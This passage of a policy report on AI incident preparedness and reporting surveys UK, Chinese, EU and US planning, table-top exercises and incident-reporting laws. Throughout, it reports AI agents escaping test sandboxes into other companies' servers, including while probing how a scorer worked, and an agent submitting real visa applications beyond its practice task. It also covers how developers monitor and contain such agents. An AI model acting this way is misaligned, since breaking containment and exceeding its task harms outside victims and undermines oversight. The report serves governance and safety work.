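In early 2026, the UK government showed little evidence of preparation. In March, the minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about what mechanisms coordinated departments' preparedness for loss of control. His answer (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) described AISI's research and the Alignment Project, a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million, but named no coordinating mechanism.

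The position had changed by 12 October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The government was working with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. It wanted to be able to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says separate plans are needed because an incident involving agents could spread faster and wider than the major incidents governments are used to, and because responding would take new expertise.

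The statement sets no threshold for activating a plan, no date for finishing one and no schedule of exercises, and it doesn't say which of the bodies would take charge. Narayan called the measures first steps, and some details may well be unsuitable for publication. But the UK's record gives some cause for doubt. In *Action stations*, a commentary for the Institute for Government's newsletter, Driscoll (2026) describes a government machine that is "not very good at preparing for things" and cites the pandemic as an example.

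Work to reduce the government's exposure is further along. Two pilots used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 software flaws across 548 code repositories in 18 departments, and the government is now extending the programme. This is what the Centre calls prevention. It leaves fewer ways in for an AI agent, whether the agent is directed by a criminal or oversteps its instructions. Officials still need to know who will receive the report when one gets through.

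### China's national emergency planning

China built on its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national plan of February 2025 includes AI security, infectious disease and network data security among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should build systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

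The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied these phases to AI in a guide for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide sorts security incidents, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guide, providers should invest in preparation, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, act quickly in an emergency, and review their own performance afterwards.

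Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI rules still deal mainly with objectionable content and ordinary security problems. Since 2023, for instance, providers of public-facing models that could sway opinion or mobilise people have had to register them and pass a security assessment, which covers topics such as core socialist values, discrimination and reliability. A model could pass even if it could help someone build a weapon.

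To fill the gap, the paper proposes frontier safety policies, which many leading AI companies outside China already have. Under such a policy, a developer announces which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what protections it will add at each threshold. It then runs the tests at set intervals. The announcement belongs to China's prevention phase and the repeated tests to its monitoring phase. The paper recommends that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and require frontier developers to maintain these policies. It defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

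The proposal has some support in China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues also point to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers who follow it must define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might reach it. The estimate is perhaps the most useful part for planners, because it gives them a rough date to work towards.

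The paper compares its proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. But the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's four breaches in 2026 all happened during tests of dangerous capabilities. A rule requiring more of these tests would create more occasions for similar accidents, unless it also specified how developers must contain the models they are testing.

### The NIST workshop

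American planning has focused on guidance for companies and response teams. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to work with industry to include AI in incident response standards. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621.

Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop by asking whether existing guidance was sufficient. The main document is NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which was only a year old at the time. The workshop report's list of future work suggests that the guidance was not sufficient. NIST expects to update the guide and explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The report also lists monitoring,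 evidence collection and information sharing as areas that need work.

The last item on the list is how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. In the hospital example, a cloud customer might have set the agent running on another company's model, and the plan's contact list would be of limited use if each expected the other to act. The report records participants' opinions, so it is better evidence of where practitioners feel unprepared than of which remedies work. The meeting it draws on also took place two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The October guidance, published in between, partly addresses developer readiness, but it too leaves a severity scoring system to future work.

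### Exercises with European officials

A table-top exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through their decisions in a simulated crisis. The most detailed public findings on AI come from three exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute, ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) presents the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

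In the first part of the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The officials could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that did not help with the second model because anyone could download it.

Participants had no clear trigger for deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a bad run of ordinary cybercrime, and debating the question delayed their response. They also could not assess FlowGPT's risks independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, they could not decide what to protect first.

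The state had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT as a national champion, so acting against the company also meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Yet Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to obtain more information from developers. A ministry would do better to write disclosure terms into the contract at the start, when it still has funding or business to offer and no failure to admit.

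The officials disagreed over whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. International negotiation was too slow to help during the crisis, and participants wanted arrangements that countries could activate quickly. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

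The long argument about thresholds is the more informative finding, because it arose from how the officials responded to the scenario. Participants also found the open-weight model harder to manage, but that was to be expected, because the organisers wrote the second turn to remove the government's leverage. Still, there were at most 60 participants, all from wealthy European countries.

### CISA's exercise and other rehearsals

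CISA held its first exercise on an AI incident in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated cyberattack that involved an AI-enabled system. They tested their response procedures and looked for ways to share information. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

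CISA planned to turn the lessons into a written playbook and then test it in a second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The playbook's definition of an incident is nearly identical to the one CISA used in the exercise. At the 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon adopted the playbook's wording for attacks on AI.

That definition covers events that jeopardise an AI system, the systems it enables or the information they hold. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents endangered other people's computers. The European scenario also had human attackers, as did a war game about a crisis over Taiwan, in which members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Rehearsing such attacks is reasonable, since criminals and hostile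 states are the more likely source of deliberate harm. But none of the three exercises seems to have covered what officials would do if an AI agent attacked without anyone directing it to.

Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a "catastrophic AI event", according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays an Axios report. They thought a cyberattack that disabled banking or the internet was among the most likely triggers. Preparing for public anger is sensible for a company, but it does little to test whether the company could help officials contain the attack. A joint exercise, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends, could test both the company's plans for public anger and its ability to help officials.

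Smaller rehearsals take little time. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Even in an exercise this short, participants can discover that two of them each thought the other had the authority to turn the system off.

### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in organisation, such as an out-of-date telephone number, a minister who lacks a power everyone assumed the minister had, or two agencies that use the same word to mean different things. In *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans don't expose operational blind spots.

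Tabletop exercises are a poor way to test whether technical measures would work, because that requires real equipment. Officials can quickly agree to isolate a network, for example, even though engineers may need a day to do it. An exercise also provides no evidence about how likely its scenario is, however vividly people remember it.

Table-top exercises also tend to start after someone has announced the problem, but in 2026 most of the delay came before that. A harder exercise would give each participant only one piece of evidence, such as a strange web form, an alert from a test or a police report about an unknown intruder, and see whether anyone connected the pieces. OpenAI's staff had similar evidence from late May and did not connect it in time.

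Acting on the lessons of an exercise matters as much as running it. The UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, but had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

### Whether planning is guesswork

No country has yet been through an AI emergency on the scale of a pandemic, so it is fair to object that detailed plans for one are guesses. COVID-19 provides evidence both for and against this objection. Britain's pandemic plan was for influenza, and the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planning for a precise scenario can lead officials to buy the wrong equipment and overlook measures the real event requires.

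Counter-terrorism planners face similar uncertainty because they rarely know the target, date or weapon in advance. They still train police, ambulance crews and hospitals to work together, because almost any attack would require it, as would other emergencies such as a gas explosion. *AI Emergency Preparedness* applies the same reasoning to AI, using scenarios that are plausible rather than certain. The paper acknowledges that some of the threats it considers would be much less likely if all its assumptions about AI progress proved false.

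In the 2024 paper's escape scenario, a company's safety staff feared that a model would hack its way out of a secure research environment. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and into other companies' servers. The imagined model was driving runaway progress in AI research and might have copied itself to a remote data centre, whereas the real agents were mostly trying to find out how a scorer worked. The scenario was fairly close to what happened but wrong about why. A plan for noticing and stopping such an agent would still have been useful, unless it relied on predicting the agent's motive.

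Using several scenarios reduces the risk of preparing for only one future. The UK's Government Office for Science has developed five for testing AI policy, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Planners can then first fund whatever helps in most of them. The sceptic's objection is stronger against costly preparations that suit only one scenario. A standing team trained only to hunt for self-copying models would be a poor use of money if the first emergency were a criminal gang using an open-weight model. A duty roster and a tested way to reach cloud providers at night would help in either emergency.

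## Voluntary reporting and agreements with AI security institutes

A government's emergency plan is of little use if nobody reports the emergency. In Britain, and at the federal level in the United States, developers still largely decide whether to tell the government about an incident. Some developers share models with an AI security institute before release. Since October 2026, developers have also had US guidance on handling and reporting control incidents, and a White House task force has told them to disclose incidents immediately. None of these arrangements carries a legal penalty of its own.

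### What the institute agreements cover

The agreements mainly cover testing and research. In August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding between its AI institute, now called CAISI, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also research how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

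AISI has similar access in the UK. According to Westminster Brief, the minister Kanishka Narayan told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. "Engaged" could mean weeks of testing or a few meetings. The public documents are more specific about research. OpenAI's memorandum with the UK government, signed in July 2025, provides for sharing technical information with AISI about capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement with AISI covers joint publications and access to the company's models, data and ideas.

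NIST did not release the text of its memoranda when it announced them, and it has since renamed the institute twice. Its announcement left several terms unexplained:

- how long before release the institute receives a model, and whether the developer removes any safeguards for the tests
- what the institute has to keep confidential, and from whom
- whether a developer has to tell the institute about an incident
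- what either side must do before it ends the agreement

Confidentiality terms could delay warnings in an emergency. If government testers saw an unreleased model reach an outside company's server, they would want to warn the company and the cyber agency at once, but a strict agreement might require them to ask the developer first. AISI disclosed what Claude Mythos 5 had done during AISI's own tests in 2026, so either its terms with Anthropic allowed this or Anthropic agreed to it.

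The public descriptions of the agreements contain very little about incidents. Workshop slides that NIST published in May 2026 help explain why. They distinguish incident reports from information sharing, which they define as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. As far as outsiders can tell, the institute agreements provide only for information sharing. A developer could give an institute every new model on time and never mention that one of its agents had broken into someone's server during an internal test. OpenAI had signed agreements with both governments well before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, yet its account of the first days of its response names neither institute.

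### If a company declines or withdraws

No UK law obliges a developer to give AISI access to an unreleased model. In the US, pre-release testing by the NSA and CAISSI under a June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog. A developer that refused would lose free specialist testing and some goodwill. Anthropic had a good reason to pause outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, since it was strengthening its defences, but the pause shows that developers can interrupt this kind of access when they see fit.

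Governments have other ways to apply pressure. Emil Michael, a senior US defence official, said in an interview that the administration would use executive tools, including export controls, on AI companies that did not cooperate with it (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Companies have some reason to take this seriously after the Commerce Department's 90-minute demand to Anthropic over its Fable model. But the threat depends on what an official regards as cooperation, so companies can't look up in advance what they have to report. Victims also can't rely on an official choosing to act.

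### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on October 16, gives the most detailed account of what a developer should do. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Four days later, the NSA (2026) said the agencies strongly encourage all organisations using AI to adopt the practices.

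*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications. Anthropic had set the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The right-hand column below applies the practices to this event as a test case.

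| Stage | Practices | What they might mean for the visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready. | Let the agent reach only the practice form. Decide who handles a stray submission. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. | Raise an alert if the agent opens a live government page, and test the alert. |
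| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Save a record of each form the agent sent. Stop the test. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Confirm that the agent can no longer reach the live site. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell the State Department which applications to discard, alert the federal agencies, and publish an account. |

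The technical advice in the first stage is mostly familiar from cybersecurity, such as giving an agent the least access it needs and having a quick way to stop it. The main addition is that NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and misconfigurations. Anthropic's July breaches are a good reason to plan this way, since they involved an open connection that staff believed was closed.

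The agencies also ask developers to work with independent auditors, but there is disagreement about who those should be. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. OpenAI did bring in one such firm, CrowdStrike, after the Hugging Face attack. These firms can trace an agent's route through a network, whereas METR was trying to find out why the agents went where they did.

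Monitoring is harder than the list suggests. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain their models in test environments, because researchers have too much data to go through. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying on AI alone for this, and that experts favour a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI. A company running thousands of agents can't have people read everything, but it can have them read a sample, and it can make sure that a serious alert reaches someone with the authority to stop a test.

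For incident response, the agencies want developers to reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for the root cause. They also want developers to have a policy for when to take a model or test offline, and executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after staff have briefed them on the risks. When OpenAI quickly restarted its cyber tests after the July outage, an executive who had to approve the restart might have asked how the agents had taken over an internal service and whether they could access anything else. But the executive might also have approved it without asking, since nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the warning signs.

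### Notifying victims, government and the public

The last three practices deal with people outside the company, who need different things from it.

To respond to an incident, an affected party needs to know which of its systems the agent entered and when, what the agent copied or changed, and which passwords to replace. It needs this information before the developer has finished investigating. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

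Early reporting is difficult because early findings are often wrong. Initial accounts of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, misstated the agents' motive. But a victim does not need to know the motive in the first few days. A two-line message with a time, an internet address and a telephone number would let its security staff start searching their logs, and the developer could correct other details later.

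Reports also have to reach the right person. The agencies ask developers to open a channel for incoming reports, so that an outsider who notices a strange agent has someone to tell. The Medicare case shows that a developer with something to report may likewise not know whom to tell at a statistics office or a police department. Governments could fix their side of the problem cheaply by publishing an address for AI incident reports and having someone read what comes in.

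Hoefer explains that the agencies created channels for developers to report both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. CISA could use a report to warn other organisations, and NIST could account for the failure in its tests and standards. The NSA is likely to be most interested in models that could threaten military or intelligence networks. A developer in the middle of an incident would probably prefer to send one report and let the agencies share it with each other.

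A single odd event is easy to dismiss, but Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly and which kinds of behaviour look alarming in tests but seldom lead to harm. Evaluators could then test for behaviour that has occurred in practice, and insurers could learn which precautions reduce losses. The reports must be comparable, because if one company reports every blocked connection and another reports only break-ins, the first will look more dangerous.

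When a company publishes an account of an incident, other developers can search their own records for the same failure, as Anthropic did in July after OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders can also check the company's version. But a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for, so the company's lawyers will want the public version to be short. A confidential report to government can include more detail if the company trusts the agency to keep it confidential.

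### The White House's demand for disclosure

In late September 2026, AI company leaders signed an accord at the White House. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signers, and say the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Around the start of October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

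Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

The Force took its first action within days. On October 9, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the Force said that developers must immediately report any incident with their models and act fast to repair the damage, according to Hoefer. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power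 over AI companies.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build the system AI labs will use to report to the government. The system should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, whose topics include "model control and accountability".

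Michael's system is meant to be broader than the October guidance, which came out the day after he got the task. The guidance covers agents that break limits without anyone directing them to. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to attack a bank, the developer could report the attack to Michael, but it would not count as a control incident under the guidance. If an agent breaks into the bank on its own during a test, both apply. Unless the first version of the reporting form accounts for this overlap, companies will end up describing the same event twice in different terms.

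### Whether any of it binds

The Force's October statement uses the word "must", but no federal reporting law makes it binding. According to the White House, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out, though some states have their own reporting laws. The accord is non-binding, and the ten practices are voluntary.

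A developer that doesn't report an incident might still get into trouble. The Force has no powers, but its members do in their main jobs, and the FTC had earlier signalled possible legal action against AI companies over product safety, Emergent writes. A company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one would also risk accusations of misleading its customers. These risks give developers reason to be careful, but they don't amount to a duty to report, because none of them specifies what must be reported, by when and to whom.

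The administration changed its approach in November, when the Force met and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The Force had concluded that the threat of enforcement could discourage companies from sharing information. At the same meeting, Michael discussed his continuing work with AI companies on standard reporting protocols. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in an opinion piece, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, that the Force's review reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how the federal government should respond.

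A US developer that discovered a breach in early December would therefore have had the agencies' guidance and channels, and an instruction to disclose "immediately", but no common severity scale.

"Immediately" also leaves unclear when the obligation begins. OpenAI could argue that its obligation to report the Hugging Face attack began only when its responders made the connection, nine days after the break-in, which would make its report look prompt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, the 2025 proposal for a legal duty, is more exact. It would give a developer 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, and would define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's pre-deployment safety case.

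### Why governments have relied on voluntary arrangements

One reason is speed. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance 97 days after OpenAI's agents first entered Hugging Face. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer, and the agencies can revise their guidance without asking Congress. They say they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. Getting companies to follow the guidance is harder than publishing it quickly, and there is no public count of the developers that have adopted all ten practices.

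Technical trust is a better argument, since there is some evidence for it. In September 2025, OpenAI described how the US institute had tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two new vulnerabilities. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, these could let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Engineers are more likely to open a product to outsiders who want to help them fix it and can't fine them for what they find. But this account comes from OpenAI, and the flaw caused the company only brief embarrassment. A company might be less open about a model that had already harmed someone.

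Governments can also learn from access to AI models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up. Testers who work with new models every month will understand an incident report faster than officials who have only read about them. CNAS wants the federal government to build both its awareness of new risks and its capacity to respond to incidents. The two seem to go together, because a response team would want to consult the people who know how a model behaves in tests.

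Access before release is especially valuable because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. An authority whose powers began when a product went on sale would have had no power over that model at the time. Voluntary agreements can cover unreleased models, but the developer chooses which models to hand over and may not think to offer a research model it has no plans to sell.

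The remaining advantage is that the definitions are flexible. Legislators have to fix a reporting threshold in advance, and they tend to set it at serious harm so that the authorities don't receive too many trivial reports. Fischer and Presta observe that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the main US state laws. The October guidance covers an agent that breaks its limits without harming anyone, so the visa applications count. If the definition proves too broad, the agencies can narrow it in the next version. The drawback is that companies have discretion too, because the definition covers only "significant" uninstructed actions and for now each developer decides what is significant.

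### What companies leave out, and who hears late

Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes unreported. Johnson writes that many of the frontier companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. This is a guess about what was possible, and "escape" may include many trivial events. But if it is even roughly right, the published cases are a small share of the total, and the companies chose most of them.

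Companies also varied in how quickly they disclosed incidents. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test run by an outside lab, and Fischer and Presta say that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. The Philadelphia police complained of a roughly two-month delay over the false murder tip, though most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Google's case and OpenAI's Medicare case are stronger evidence against voluntary reporting, because those companies seem to have known what had happened and waited.

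The victims had little recourse. Parnes's complaint that the October guidance leaves them exposed is fair, since no official checks whether a developer has coordinated with them. For now, a victim's best protection is its own monitoring, as at Hugging Face, but the owner of a small wiki or a local government website can't be expected to match that.

Competition makes the problem worse. The six signers that Fischer and Presta name do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A company that reports its incidents candidly gets bad headlines, letters from members of Congress and perhaps a lawsuit, while a competitor that has the same problem but doesn't report it avoids all of these. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the most in 2026 and attracted much of the criticism, but their disclosures don't show that their agents misbehaved the most. The November move to limit liability should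 reduce this disadvantage somewhat, but it can't do much about bad publicity.

Developers have responded mainly by publishing more and changing their own procedures. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate part of the incident, and Anthropic published an assessment of its breaches. These documents are far more detailed than any reporting form an agency is likely to design. But the companies decided what to cover, and OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation.

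The US government has so far answered the criticism with warnings in October and an offer of relief in November, and the two may work well together once Michael's system exists. The British government has defended its approach by pointing to other laws. When an MP asked in May whether voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, Narayan replied that Britain regulates AI at the point of use and that ministers had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Another MP, Anneliese Dodds, pointed out that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan said that a number of those images were illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that it was having "ongoing conversations" about further policy.

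That answer is reasonable for Grok, whose images were publicly visible. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks its limits inside a developer's test environment, where there may be no user, no illegal content and nobody outside the company who knows about the incident.

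## Reporting duties set by law, compared with voluntary reporting

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Unlike the US federal guidance, these laws apply even to developers that would prefer not to report. But legislators wrote most of these reporting duties with disasters in mind. AI agents entered or misused dozens of outside systems in 2026, and as far as the public record shows, developers formally reported only one case under such a law, the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI reported to the EU.

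### The duties in force and the duties to come

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to other authorities | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
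| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developers of similar models that are built or operated in New York | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may pass reports to other authorities | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
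| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little or no practical effect yet) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets | Set by each member state |

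SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
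3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour doesn't count.

The first item does not cover property damage from stolen weights. Only a second version of the definition, which the law uses for its whistleblower protections, includes it.

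A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and a note of whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office might learn from these that a company is worried about an unreleased model, even if no incident ever qualifies for a report.

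New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original provisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, and the new version follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

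The New York and California laws still differ, most obviously in their reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and makes developers register with the state, while California protects whistleblowers. Illinois' SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline, and Fischer and Presta find that it uses essentially the same definition as the other two states.

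The EU has two separate reporting duties. One is in Article 55 of the AI Act and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, has this risk. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has published a template for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

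The Act sets no deadline in days for this duty, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. A company that signs the Code promises a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Meta still has to report without "undue delay" under Article 55, but it can argue for longer about what that means.

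Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the article's first purpose as early warning, so that national authorities can spot harmful patterns across many products. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, until as late as December 2027 for products like hiring software. Without those rules, Article 73 applies to almost no one, so probably no company has had to report under it in 2026.

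### When each clock starts

Each of these deadlines runs from when the company learns of the incident, not from when it happens. California counts from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer has determined that one occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which describes the version agreed in December 2025. The Code of Practice counts from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

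Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report once it knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to the developers' guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. California similarly allows a developer to amend its report.

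OpenAI's responders linked the company's agents to the breach at Hugging Face on July 20, 2026. If every law had been in force and had covered the breach, New York's deadline would have been July 23, the Code's July 25 and California's August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so it could have met all three deadlines, even though its agents had first entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

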